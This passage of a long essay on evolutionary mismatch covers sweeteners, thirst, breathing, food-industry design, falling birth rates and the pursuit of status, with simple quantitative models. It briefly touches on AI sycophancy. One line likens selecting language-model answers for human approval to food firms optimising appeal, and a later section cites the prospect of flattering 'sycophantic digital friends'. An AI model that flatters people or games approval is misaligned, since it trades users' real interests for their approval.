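These findings fit evolutionary mismatch, but they would also fit if town life harmed any human body, whatever its ancestry. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a trait that selection favored in the old conditions and that does harm in the new ones. A gene variant that helps the Turkana cope with scarce water may be one. Live Science's *Unique gene variants in the Turkana people of Kenya* reports that urban Turkana had poorer kidney profiles than rural ones, which hints that the variant may be harmful where water is plentiful and food is starchy. These studies measured health and didn't count surviving children, so they don't show how far appetite now fails its evolutionary objective.

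### Sweetness without energy

Artificial sweeteners provide the cue of sweetness with almost none of the energy that usually comes with it. If appetite accurately tracked energy intake, someone who drank a diet soda would be hungrier later and eat enough other food to replace the missing energy. The sweetener would then be useless for losing weight.

De Ruyter and colleagues (2012), in *A Trial of Sugar-free or Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Body Weight in Children*, gave 641 Dutch children one small drink a day for 18 months. Half the children got sugar, about 104 kcal a day, and half got sweeteners, and they did not know which. The sugar group gained 7.4 kg and the sweetener group 6.4 kg, so the children given sweeteners did not fully make up for the missing energy. Katan and colleagues (2016) later estimated that the thinner children had made up about 65 percent of it and the heavier ones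 only 13 percent.

Trials in adults mostly agree. A World Health Organization review (2022), *Health effects of the use of non-sugar sweeteners*, found that people assigned to sweeteners weighed about 0.7 kg less on average, mainly when the comparison group consumed sugar. The organization still advises against using sweeteners to control weight, because long-term observational studies link them to weight gain and diabetes. This may be because people who are already gaining weight switch to diet drinks.

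People come to eat more of a flavor that brings little energy, so they might also learn to stop treating sweetness as a sign of energy. But most people who use sweeteners also eat sugar, so sweetness still predicts energy some of the time. An unreliable cue takes longer to unlearn, as with the irregular food patches in the previous section.

Mistaking a sweet food with no energy in it for a source of energy is a recognition failure. This mistake would have harmed an ancestor who was short of food, but it does some good for someone who already eats too much. It partly cancels a link failure, which is that sweet food no longer helps a person who has energy to spare.

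### Thirst, warmth, breath and pain

Other drives work well in modern life. Most people with access to water drink about enough without counting glasses. Thirst increases when the salts in the blood become slightly too concentrated, and the kidneys excrete surplus water.

Feedback of this kind keeps errors small. Suppose some disturbance pushes the body away from its set point by d units an hour, and the body corrects a fraction k of the current error x each hour. The error stops growing when correction equals disturbance, at

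x = d / k.

If d is 1 and k is 0.5, the error settles at 2. If k is 0.01, the error approaches 100. If k is zero, as it might be between Speakman's two limits, the error grows for as long as the disturbance lasts.

Correction is harder when feedback is delayed. Swallowed water takes time to reach the blood, so an animal that kept drinking until its blood recovered would drink too much. *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* describes how drinking quenches thirst within minutes, before the body has absorbed the water. Thirst therefore relies on a proxy in the mouth, much as appetite does, and the proxy can be wrong. According to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, gargling relieves thirst in dehydrated people for about 15 minutes. Strong salt water also relieves it at first, but the thirst returns within an hour.

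Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, studied this proxy with *sham drinking*, in which water passes through the mouth but the body does not absorb it. Sham drinking quieted the brain cells that promote thirst for tens of minutes, in proportion to the amount drunk. The effect faded with repetition. The animals had learned that water in the mouth is soon followed by water in the blood, and they unlearned this when it stopped being true. Sham drinking affects thirst as a sweetener affects appetite, except that the body detects the lack of water sooner and responds to it more strongly.

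People can still override thirst. In *Hyponatremia among Runners in the Boston Marathon*, Almond and colleagues (2005) found that 13 percent of the 488 runners they tested after the 2002 race had too little sodium in their blood, and three had dangerously little. The main warning sign was weight gain during the race, which means a runner drank more than they lost. Endurance athletes had often heard advice to drink before feeling thirsty, and long exercise can also make the kidneys hold on to water.

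Temperature regulation has similar strengths. Someone who is cold shivers, puts on a coat or goes indoors, and feels the result almost at once. A heated room is new in evolutionary terms, but it does keep the body warm. But alcohol widens the blood vessels in the skin, so a drinker outdoors in winter may feel warmer while losing heat faster.

The urge to breathe can fail more dangerously. It depends mainly on carbon dioxide in the blood and responds only weakly to oxygen until oxygen is very low. For nearly all of human history this was a good proxy, because a person who holds their breath or suffocates accumulates carbon dioxide while running out of oxygen. But when an aircraft loses cabin pressure, people keep breathing out carbon dioxide normally as their oxygen falls, so they may feel well, even cheerful, until they pass out. Swimmers who breathe hard before a long dive lower their carbon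 dioxide and can also lose consciousness before they feel a need for air. In both cases the set point and the prompt feedback still work, but they regulate carbon dioxide when the danger is a lack of oxygen.

Pain also comes quickly and shows where the damage is. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. But pain can persist after an injury has healed, and opioids can relieve it without repairing the damage.

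These four drives may do well partly because they track conditions inside the body, which are hard to imitate from outside. Engineering also helps, since people have built houses, pipes and heating that meet the real needs. Where people have changed the air, they have had to add oxygen masks and alarms.

### When firms design for appetite

Food companies have a reason to make products that people buy again, whether or not the products nourish them. They can test recipes on tasters, keep the ones that sell and drop the rest. A food company resembles a cuckoo in this respect, although it needs its customers to stay alive and faces competitors, critics and regulators.

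A simple model shows what such selection does. Suppose a food's appeal is the sum of a part that goes with nourishment and a part that does not, and that the two vary independently with normal distributions. If the variances are V and W, the share of a food's above-average appeal that comes from nourishment is, on average,

V / (V + W).

Suppose that among wild foods, the variance in appeal due to nourishment (V) is 9 and the variance due to everything else (W) is 1, so nourishment accounts for 90 percent of the total. Manufacturers can vary flavor, color and texture far more freely. If that raises W to 36, nourishment's share falls to 20 percent, and appeal becomes a poor guide to nourishment. Appealing foods are still slightly more nourishing than average under these assumptions. They become less nourishing than average only if making food appealing or cheap reduces its nourishment, as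 when a manufacturer removes fiber to make bread softer. The same variance calculation applies when developers select a language model's answers for human approval.

Adding sugar makes a drink more appealing only up to a peak, which the food industry calls the "bliss point". Beyond that, people like it less. The response to sugar is therefore limited, unlike a midge's open-ended response to polarized light. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* notes that people also tire of a food as they eat it. This gives firms a reason to combine sugar with fat, salt and varied textures, and to sell many versions.

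It's hard to say how much of modern overeating results from this pressure. Hall's participants did not find the ultra-processed meals more pleasant, and people have other reasons to choose processed food. In that trial, the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week for ultra-processed meals and $151 for unprocessed ones. Ultra-processed food also keeps longer and takes less time to prepare. Not all commercial products lead people to eat quickly. Forde and colleagues assembled their slow diet from familiar foods in Dutch supermarkets, and it cost about €37 a day, one euro more than the fast diet.

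## Sexual desire, parenthood and low birth rates

In the usual evolutionary account of low birth rates, ancestors who desired sex had babies, and those who became attached to their babies kept them alive. Selection could therefore favor reproduction without giving anyone a wish for descendants. Contraception then let people have sex without having babies. Couples make this separation themselves, unlike the separation of sweetness from nourishment, which food companies make for their customers. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that many evolutionary psychologists accept some version of this account, but that almost nobody has developed it into a theory of why fertility fell.

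This is a link failure, like the grebes' choice of fish ponds, except that the people who feel the desire know that sex causes pregnancy and can break the link on purpose. In 1778 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that the "fatal secrets" of contraception, "unknown to any animal but man", had reached the countryside.

Sexual desire explains why people who want no more children keep having sex, but it doesn't explain why they want no more children.

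### Birth control before the pill

Most of the fall in the number of children per mother in Europe happened before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, the fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three began in most European countries in the late 19th century and ended around 1970.

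The decline in births started even earlier in France. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) uses family trees from a genealogy website to date its start to about 1760, more than a century before any other country's. France was poor then and about half of its children died before the age of five, so neither wealth nor better child survival can easily explain the timing. Condoms, made of linen or animal gut, were expensive and uncommon, so couples had to rely mainly on withdrawal. Most societies know about withdrawal, according to Potts and Campbell's *History of Contraception*.

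Withdrawal often fails, but even an unreliable method can greatly reduce births. Suppose a woman conceives with probability p in each fertile month, a method prevents a fraction e of conceptions, and each birth is followed or preceded by m months in all when she cannot conceive. The average time between births is then

m + 1 / (p(1 − e)).

If p is 0.2 and m is 20, births come 25 months apart without birth control and 70 months apart with a method that prevents 90 percent of conceptions. Over 20 years, a woman would have nine or ten births without birth control and three or four with it.

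The method was old, so something must have made French couples more willing to use it. Blanc argues that the Catholic Church had lost influence. In 1791 the revolutionary government required priests to swear allegiance to the state, and he uses the share who refused to measure how strong the Church remained in each place. Fertility fell later where more priests refused. Before 1760, the same measure had no relation to fertility. Blanc also compared people born in the same district whose parents came from different ones, and those with parents from more religious districts had more children. Local wages or prices can't easily explain that difference. The relation was strongest in densely populated places, which suggests to Blanc that people there already had reasons to want fewer children and could now act on them.

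British fertility turned sharply downward in 1877. *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2021) found that fertility also fell at that time among culturally British households in Canada, the United States and South Africa, compared with their non-British neighbors. Beach and Hanlon suggest that the cause was the trial that year of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a pamphlet on birth control. The trial may have spread information about birth control, made the subject respectable, or both.

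British couples who married in the 1930s and 1940s preferred withdrawal or abstinence to the condoms and female barrier methods available, according to Campop (2025). Abstinence doesn't fit the usual account well, because couples who abstain give up sex itself to avoid a birth. Some other goal must have outweighed their sexual desire.

### Why people want fewer children

One candidate is the success of the children they already have. The ornithologist David Lack argued that birds lay about as many eggs as they can find food for, and the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues proposed that people likewise evolved to have as many children as they have the resources to raise. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe how this tendency could go wrong in a modern economy. Rare skills bring high salaries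 and prestige, so parents keep finding reasons to spend more on each child, as though the spending would eventually bring them more descendants.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose parents divide resources R equally among n children, and each child's prospects in life are (R/n)ᵃ. The total for the family is

n × (R/n)ᵃ = Rᵃ × n¹⁻ᵃ.

If a is below 1, each additional child raises the total. If a is above 1, so that doubling the spending on a child more than doubles its prospects, each additional child lowers the total, and parents who care about it should stop at one. But the number of grandchildren rises with n where nearly every child survives and can afford to have children. The parents' proxy goal, their children's prospects, then favors a small family, even though a large one would produce more grandchildren, which is the objective.

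Small families did benefit children in some places. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* reports that the children of couples who limited their families grew taller on average. In Bangladesh, researchers interviewed 799 women to compare theories of fertility decline, and women who moved to cities and earned more had fewer children (*Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013)). Their paper, *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models* (2013), concludes that economic factors and parental investment explained fertility best, though several causes seemed to reinforce one another.

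Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder doubt that this is just an old strategy failing in new conditions, because they find little sign that parents used it in the past. High fertility often reduced child survival, but in every study they review except one, women who had more births still ended up with more surviving children. Brothers competed where families passed on land or herds. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and lower reproductive success, whereas siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed the land. But parents in such societies usually favored an heir instead of having fewer children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that people today may be protecting their own careers and standing as much as their children's, which would also help explain why some have no children.

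Another explanation is that people copy one another. Children learn from teachers, friends and admired strangers as well as from parents, so a preference for small families can spread even though the people who hold it have fewer children to teach. Suppose couples with the preference have b children, other couples have B, and each couple with the preference also wins over m of other people's children. While the preference is rare, its share of the population grows if

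b + m > B.

If couples who prefer small families have two children and other couples have four, each small-family couple must persuade more than two outsiders for the preference to spread. A teacher might do that in a single class. Colleran describes more detailed models in which a preference for small families can also spread, despite strong natural selection against it, if people learn enough from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm.

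Copying fits the French and British evidence well, particularly the way fertility norms moved with migrants. It explains the start of the decline less well, because most of the models assume that high-status people already have small families. Studies of social networks also differ on how much people learn about contraception from those around them.

A third group of explanations concerns competition for status. *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility* (Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper, 2016) presents a model in which parents invest in their children's social status as well as their health and skills. In the model, fertility falls most when inequality is high and competition is intense. Status is relative, so if every family pays for more schooling, none gets ahead and all have a reason to pay for still more. This response is open-ended, though other people's spending drives it rather than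 a physical cue. Paul Hooper told the World Economic Forum (2016) that birth control, lower child mortality and longer education were very important but "insufficient" to explain how far family sizes had fallen.

The three explanations are hard to separate in practice. A lawyer with one child may be investing in that child, imitating her colleagues or trying to keep up with them, and she may not know which. Colleran proposes that different causes may have started the decline, spread it and kept fertility low afterward.

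### Swedish families over four generations

If small families produce richer and better educated children, those children might eventually have more descendants. Having few children would then be a good way to reproduce, and there would be no mismatch. Testing this requires following families for several generations.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, did so with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The researchers used hospital records and a census to find the social position of these people's parents and how many children the parents had. They used national registers to trace the cohort's descendants up to the end of 2009. They measured school marks, university entry and family income for the cohort, their children and their grandchildren, as well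 as survival to age 16, marriage before 40 and number of children.

Some descendants were still too young to have finished having children, so the researchers also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness as

F = Σ rᵢ × vᵢ,

where the sum runs over living descendants. Here rᵢ is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member (one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild and so on), and vᵢ is the number of further children the descendant could expect at Swedish birth and death rates in 2009. A granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.4.

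Children from small families did fare better socially. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two were more likely to enter university, and in standard deviations, their school marks were 0.33 higher and their family incomes 0.21 higher. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off. They lasted to the cohort's grandchildren but shrank. The number of children in the original family explained 2 percent of the variation in the cohort's education and 0.3 percent of the variation in their grandchildren's.

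Goodman and colleagues found no matching reproductive benefit. Descendants of small families were no more likely to marry and did not have more children. Cohort members from the largest families had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from the smallest. Estimated fitness also rose almost linearly with the number of children cohort members themselves had, with no sign of leveling off even in the largest families. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

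Some of that relation is built into the measure, since people with more children have more descendants to count. But the relation also stayed linear, which is evidence against a trade-off between having more children and having more successful ones. A trade-off could still be hidden if healthier or more energetic couples had both, although the researchers adjusted for the parents' social position. They also studied only one part of Sweden, which has a generous welfare state and stayed out of both world wars, so these families never faced the kind of disaster in which inherited wealth might decide whose children survived. Theorists have tried to model small, wealthy lineages outlasting larger ones through such crises, but Colleran reports that conditions under which this happens have proved extremely difficult to find.

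Results from elsewhere are mixed. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found a trade-off between the number of children and their later success among pre-industrial Finns, and Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, cite a possible modern case of this trade-off. Still, the Swedish study is strong evidence that people in at least one rich country could have left more descendants by having more children.

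### The wish for children

Most people who can avoid having children have them anyway. The Uppsala cohort averaged 1.7 children each, or 2.3 among those who had any, so roughly three quarters became parents. Their own children, many of whom could use the pill, averaged 1.8, or 2.3 among those who had any, so nearly four fifths became parents. Some of these births were accidents, but accidents are a less likely explanation when contraception is reliable. People still wanted children, or were at least willing to have them, when they could have sex without pregnancy.

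Fertility treatment is clearer evidence of a desire for children, because couples choose it deliberately. They go through injections, operations and repeated disappointment for the chance of a baby. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in 1978, too recently for selection to have adapted people to the procedure. The same understanding of reproduction that some couples use to prevent births helps others conceive when sex alone has failed. Planning can therefore either break or restore the link between a desire and reproduction, depending on what else the planner wants.

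People also become attached to children who are not genetically related to them. Unlike the warblers that feed a cuckoo chick, adoptive parents know that the child is not their own. If the drive's target is an infant in one's care, adoption is another link failure, because caring for the infant no longer helps to spread the carer's genes. In the past it usually would have. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe how grandparents and other relatives have long helped to raise children, so an infant who needed care was often a relative.

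Adoption need not reduce reproductive success by much. An infertile couple who adopt give up few or no births, so the loss L from the first section is close to zero, apart from any help they might have given to relatives' children. Many couples try treatment before they consider adopting, perhaps because they want a genetic child, want to experience pregnancy, or expect adoption to take too long. Some use donated eggs or sperm and raise a child related to only one of them, or to neither.

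### Inherited differences in fertility

If some people inherit a stronger wish for children than others, birth control should make that difference affect fertility more. A weak wish for children did little to reduce a person's fertility when sex led to births whether or not anyone wanted them, but now it can lead a person to have no children.

Studies of twins suggest that genes do affect how many children people have. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. The simplest estimate is

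h² = 2 × (r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If the correlations were 0.35 and 0.20, heritability would be 30 percent. Mills and Tropf (2024), in *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, report estimates of 24 to 43 percent for women's number of children and 24 to 28 percent for men's, though some studies found no effect. Studies that measure common genetic variants directly put the figure for women nearer 10 percent.

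In a stable environment, the heritability of number of children should be close to zero, because genetic variants that increased it would have spread until everyone had them. It may not be zero partly because some of these variants had little effect until people could choose the size of their families. Different variants also seem to matter in different countries and periods, since up to 75 percent of the genetic effect on number of children disappears when researchers pool data across them.

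The expected change from selection is small. If nothing else changes, average fertility should rise in each generation by about

h² × (variance in number of children) / (average number of children).

If the number of children people have is 10 percent heritable, with an average and a variance of 2, selection raises the average by 0.1 children per generation. Culture can lower it much faster. The parents of the Uppsala cohort averaged 3.2 children, and the cohort members who became parents averaged 2.3.

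Mills and Tropf describe the same contrast in the timing of births. Among British and Dutch women born in the 20th century, those with a genetic tendency to start early had more children, so the variants involved should have become more common. Yet women in most industrialized countries now have their first child four or five years later than in the 1970s. But selection can have a measurable effect in a small population. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* (Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues, 2017) found that women's age at first birth had evolved during the period covered by its genealogical records.

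None of this shows selection for the wish to have children itself. Genes could also affect fertility through sperm quality, impulsiveness or the age at which someone leaves school, and some of the variants found so far have known links to infertility. Selection on the wish is plausible, but to show it, researchers would need to measure the wish separately from births. Families also pass on their preferences by example. Colleran cites the Old Order Anabaptists, who often have large families in low-fertility America. She also cites a model in which preferences for large families eventually take over unless new ways of life that favor small families keep appearing.

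### Unused sperm donation

Wanting to raise a child is different from wanting to reproduce as much as possible. Sperm donation helps distinguish the two, because a donor can have genetic children without sex, without raising them and often without meeting them. In Goodman and colleagues' formula, a donor's biological child has the same relatedness to him as one he raised. Most men never apply to donate. If a man raises two children and could father ten more through a clinic, at little risk to the first two, his loss L from never applying is ten children.

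There are other reasons for not donating sperm. Clinics turn away many applicants and often limit the number of families per donor, and in some countries the children can later learn who the donor was. Many men have never considered donating. But people overcome much greater obstacles for sex, money or a child of their own, so probably few men have reproduction itself as a strong goal. The evidence would also fit a weaker wish for genetic descendants, alongside other wishes. A few men have fathered hundreds of children by donation, and some of them may be trying to reproduce as much as possible, though they may also enjoy being needed.

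Stulp and colleagues report that evolutionary psychologists and most behavioral ecologists, who otherwise disagree a good deal about modern fertility, agree that people have no general mechanism for maximizing fitness. People plan, but they don't look five generations ahead. Nor could selection have favored an urge to donate sperm before artificial insemination existed, any more than it could have favored an aversion to asphalt in mayflies before there were roads. (Egg donation is a weaker test, since it requires hormone injections and a minor operation.)

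By the standard of selection, then, low fertility in rich countries is a failure, and men passing up sperm donation is a larger one. Low fertility isn't necessarily a failure for the people concerned. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder point out that selection can favor having another child even when this makes the parents and their existing children worse off. People don't have to put reproduction first. Low fertility is a loss by their own standard when they have fewer children than they wanted, as when a couple who wanted three can afford only one, but not when a couple wanted two and had two.

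## The pursuit of social status

Contraception is a common example of evolution failing to give people its objective, since people often chose to have sex without having children once they could. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that the desire for status doesn't fit this pattern.

The markers of status differ greatly between cultures. Money, military success, technical skill and frequent citation by other scientists can all bring status, though they look and sound almost nothing alike. People still work out what brings status where they live, and some pursue it for decades through careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved. They also compete for reputation on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. Tyre contrasts this with men's sexual preferences, which respond to visible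 features, such as smooth skin, that once correlated with health and fertility. Because the preference is for the features themselves, a man still finds an attractive woman attractive after learning that she is infertile.

If Tyre is right, a common explanation of why people don't pursue reproduction itself is incomplete. The explanation is that evolution can only instill goals close to the senses, such as a sweet taste or an orgasm, and couldn't have made people want genetic fitness because nobody had the concept. Goals close to the senses would stop serving reproduction as soon as conditions changed, as attraction to polarized light did for mayflies. But status seems to be an abstract goal that each person has to learn to recognize.

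Many readers objected, and Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed its claim. The example suggests that selection can sometimes connect an animal's planning to an abstract idea, but evolution did not make people pursue fitness, and the example doesn't establish that aligning AI will be easy. Tyre offers two guesses about why people evolved to pursue status rather than fitness. People who sought status and sex may have left more descendants than people who deliberately tried to maximize their descendants would have, or status may have been easier for genes to specify.

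### Drawing the target around the arrow

Tyre raised the worry that the argument defines the drive's target after the fact, because "status" may be our name for whatever the drive turned out to pursue. One reviewer of the post agreed, arguing that with slightly different genes, people would have pursued something slightly different and called that status. As an example, the reviewer said that learning that grooming marks status in some primates did not make them want to be groomed.

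An independent definition of status would make Tyre's claim testable. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines status as how much a person gets, relative to others in their group, of what its members compete for, above all respect and admiration. By this definition, a forum moderator has status if other members defer to her, but someone who plays a video game for a thousand hours without anyone knowing gains none. Other readers had offered video games and music fandom as cases where the drive for status misfires, and the reviewer replied that these also bring status, just not the kind those readers respect. That reply is fair for a game with an admiring audience, but if it also covers solitary play, nothing could count as a misfire. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure how often people's efforts earn them deference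 in unfamiliar settings, but Tyre gives only examples.

Another commenter doubted that status is a single goal. Tyre's examples show people using their knowledge of the world to gain status and planning for it over years, but not that one purpose unites those plans or that they aim at anything a theorist could define in advance. The commenter thinks most people have a collection of loosely related motives, though a few may pursue status more single-mindedly. People also plan for years around having children, and change their appearance in ways they expect partners to like, so status may differ less from sex and parenthood than Tyre suggests.

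### A reward for approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, thinks people can seek status without genes that specify it. In *Social status part 2/2*, he proposed that people inherit a drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, and that leadership follows from these. He now traces the wish for admiration to what he calls *Approval Reward*. In a comment on Tyre's post, he says this reward occurs mainly when someone else, especially a friend or idol, has a good feeling while thinking about or dealing with us. A bad feeling has the opposite effect. The reward begins with people who are physically present, then spreads to similar situations, such as praise online.

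Learning could do the rest. Let V be how much a person values some marker, such as a title, and let a be the approval they receive when they display it. A simple learning rule changes V after each experience to

V + k(a − V),

where k is the speed of learning. If k is 0.2 and a newcomer to a culture starts with V at zero, ten experiences bring V to 89 percent of a. The result is the same for a title, a scar or a herd of cattle. The genes have to specify the reward but none of the markers.

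Byrnes imagines a boy who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and, at dinner, dreams of being a film star. The boy may have no concept, even an implicit one, that connects the two desires. His brain marks each imagined future as attractive, and he plans for whichever one he is thinking about. Tyre replies that people pursue prestige so consistently, and in such varied forms, that some implicit concept probably guides them.

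These accounts make different predictions about praise that brings no standing with anyone else. Someone guided by a concept of status should lose interest in it, whereas someone guided by approval may keep seeking it. Byrnes suggests that people could become addicted to "sycophantic digital friends". That would be a recognition failure, in which a program that flatters everyone triggers a drive for the good opinion of other people.

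Byrnes also doubts that evolution could have used the same method to make people want fitness. Approval Reward relies on an overlap between the ideas "I am happy" and "you are happy", which lets one person's feelings matter to another. No similar overlap connects a present feeling with the number of one's descendants, which nobody can count until long after death. If he is right, status is a special case, and we can't infer from it that selection could instill just any abstract goal.

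On either account, people learn new cues for status in each generation, whereas mayflies cannot learn new cues for water. This learning protects the drive for status from many recognition failures, but it does not prevent a link failure, because people can learn what brings status without learning whether status still leads to having more children.

### Judging rank by wealth

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people do misread one important cue. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, he compares detecting rank to detecting water. Water always had the same smell and feel, so our ancestors could have evolved to recognize it by either. Which one they used would matter only if they later met something that smelled like water but didn't feel like it.

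Hanson proposes that people likewise evolved to judge their rank in a large community by their absolute wealth. Until the Industrial Revolution, average wealth rarely differed much between societies for long, so a person with many possessions usually did rank high. Since then, nearly everyone in industrial countries has become rich by older standards and so overestimates their rank.

The error could be large. Suppose people compare their wealth with a fixed ancestral distribution in which a tenfold difference spans two standard deviations. If everyone becomes ten times richer, the median person will feel richer than 98 percent of people. Someone poorer than 90 percent of their neighbors will still feel richer than about three quarters of them.

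Hanson uses this error to explain why people in industrial societies live longer, fight less, spend more years at school and take more interest in politics, as he thinks high-ranking people always tended to. It would also explain some of the fall in births, if people who feel close to the top delay having children to compete for a position that would once have let them raise many. In 2023 he qualified this explanation of falling births. Real kings did have many children, so he argued that people today must lack whatever cue kings used to recognize that they had reached the top, perhaps seeing others obey their orders.

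The evidence for this is indirect. Hanson matches one assumption to many historical trends, most of which have other possible causes. A reader pointed out that people may fight less because losing their property no longer puts them at risk of starving. The same reader mentioned a hypothesis that poorer people in rich countries gain weight because they sense their low relative rank, which once meant a danger of famine. If that is true, at least one response to rank depends on relative wealth. Hanson limits his claim to rank in the wider community and accepts that people have better cues to their standing among those they know. This makes the claim more believable but harder to test, since most of the deference people receive comes from those they know.

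### Status and children in nonindustrial societies

Whether people still recognize status is a separate question from whether status leads to more children. von Rueden and Jaeggi collected 288 results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies. The studies measured status by strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. They measured reproduction by births, surviving children, child deaths, success in finding partners, or characteristics of a man's wife, such as her age.

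Men with higher status reproduced more, but the average correlation was only 0.19, so status accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. For other male primates, the correlation was about 0.66 (reported as 0.80 on a different scale). The comparison is uneven because the primate studies measured only mating. Still, the link could be weaker in humans because people depend on one another for food and often join forces against a man who tries to dominate them.

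The link was about equally strong among foragers (0.18), gardeners (0.17) and farmers (0.18). It was stronger among herders (0.29), but that figure rests on only 15 results. The link also did not depend on whether researchers measured status by strength, hunting, wealth or influence. A drive to gain whatever the local group admires would therefore have helped a man about equally in all of these societies, but a drive for hunting skill alone would not have helped him where people admired cattle instead.

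Marriage customs made more difference. Even without modern contraception, the link between status and number of surviving children was weaker in monogamous societies (0.19) than in societies where some men had several wives (0.30).

### Four centuries of English wills

England has unusually long records of wealth and family size. Wills often list a man's surviving children as well as his property. Clark and Hamilton found that among men who made wills between 1585 and 1638, the richest left twice as many children as the poorest.

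Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Malthus to modernity*, extended this to 14,865 wills of men who died between 1500 and 1914. Rich men who married before about 1780 had more than four surviving children on average, while those who married later had three or fewer. Poorer men's families grew over the same period until the difference disappeared. In an earlier version of the paper, they also described a third period, beginning around 1890, in which the higher classes had fewer children than the lower ones.

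Wills are a selective record. Clark and Cummins estimate that in 1862 about 65 percent of high-status men left a will that went through the courts, compared with 2 percent of men in the lowest group. They compared 47 men who left such wills with 48 who did not and found no difference in marriage or number of children, but the sample was small and came from a single year.

A different set of records casts doubt on the advantage of the very rich. de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, used parish registers and paid particular attention to women who never married or never had children. They write the average number of surviving children in a social class as

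n = m × (1 − z) × b × (1 − d),

where m is the share of women who marry, z the share of wives who have no children, b the number of births per mother and d the share of children who die before 15.

An invented example shows why the first two terms matter. Suppose that upper-class mothers raise 4.5 children on average, middle-class mothers 4 and lower-class mothers 3.4. If 60 percent of upper-class women become mothers, and 80 percent in the other two classes, the averages for all women are 2.7, 3.2 and 2.7. De la Croix and colleagues report roughly this pattern. Upper-class parents had the most surviving children, but so many upper-class people stayed single or childless that their class as a whole averaged no more than the lowest. Farmers and traders in the middle had the highest average. An older study that Clark and Cummins cite also found that the richest ducal families usually had fewer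 surviving children than the English average. So more wealth probably went with more children across most of the range but not at the top.

The later reversal also happened outside England. In *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025) report that as countries across the world industrialized, richer people generally went from having more children than poorer people to having fewer. They also report that the relation is becoming positive again in a number of rich countries, probably because work and family have become easier to combine. If so, the relation has changed direction twice within about ten generations, which is probably too short a time for the drive for status to have changed much.

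### Income, assets and sex in the United States

Even within one country and generation, the relation between wealth and number of children depends on how researchers measure wealth. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, analyzed an American survey that began in 1979 and followed people born between 1957 and 1964. They compared how many surviving children each person had at age 45 or older with the person's typical income from work and typical net worth (assets minus debts) over adult life.

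| Group | People with higher income had | People with higher net worth had |
|---|---|---|
| White women | fewer children | more children |
| Black women | fewer children | no clear difference |
| Hispanic women | fewer children | no clear difference |
| White men | more children | no clear difference |
| Black men | fewer children | more children |
| Hispanic men | more children | no clear difference |

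The result for women's income may be partly due to reverse causation. Among white women, those who gave birth had tended to earn less in the year before, but income two or three years earlier was usually unrelated to whether they gave birth. Stulp and colleagues think having children reduced these women's earnings, especially as most American employers offer no paid maternity leave. In Sweden, where leave is generous and pay during it depends on previous income, women who earn more are more likely to become mothers.

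The choice of when to measure income can also affect the answer. An earlier study of the same survey used people's income in 2010, when they were at least 45 and had already had nearly all their children, so that income can't have influenced the decision to have those children. Stulp and colleagues instead used income from every age and found that the relations were usually strongest between the ages of 25 and 35.

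Family size also varied too little for wealth to affect it much. About twice as many white Americans had exactly two children as would be expected if births occurred at random at the same average rate. People with a higher net worth were usually somewhat less likely to have a third child. Income and assets are among the things that bring status, but none of these measures is status itself.

### Mating without children

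Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, separated two links that usually occur together, one from status to sex and the other from sex to children. In a representative sample of men in an industrial society, he found no correlation between status and number of children. He also estimated each man's *potential* fertility from how often he had sex, and status accounted for as much as 62 percent of the variation in this estimate (a correlation of 0.79).

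If status affects fertility only through sex, then in a simple linear model the overall correlation is

r(status, children) = r(status, sex) × r(sex, children).

If the first term is 0.79 and the second is 0.5, the overall correlation is 0.40. If contraception lowers the second term to 0.05, the overall correlation falls to 0.04, which no study of ordinary size would detect, even though the first term is unchanged.

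Pérusse concludes that without contraception and monogamy, status would still bring men more children. The estimate of potential fertility assumes that men and women would behave much the same without birth control, though they might well be more cautious. Even without that assumption, the finding shows that status still helped these men to mate, as it had in many traditional societies, although it no longer brought them larger families.

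### Scoring the target and the link separately

Suppose a man gains k steps in rank over his life, each step adds v surviving children, and the time and money he spends on competing cost him c. Compared with a man who ignores status, he has

k × v − c

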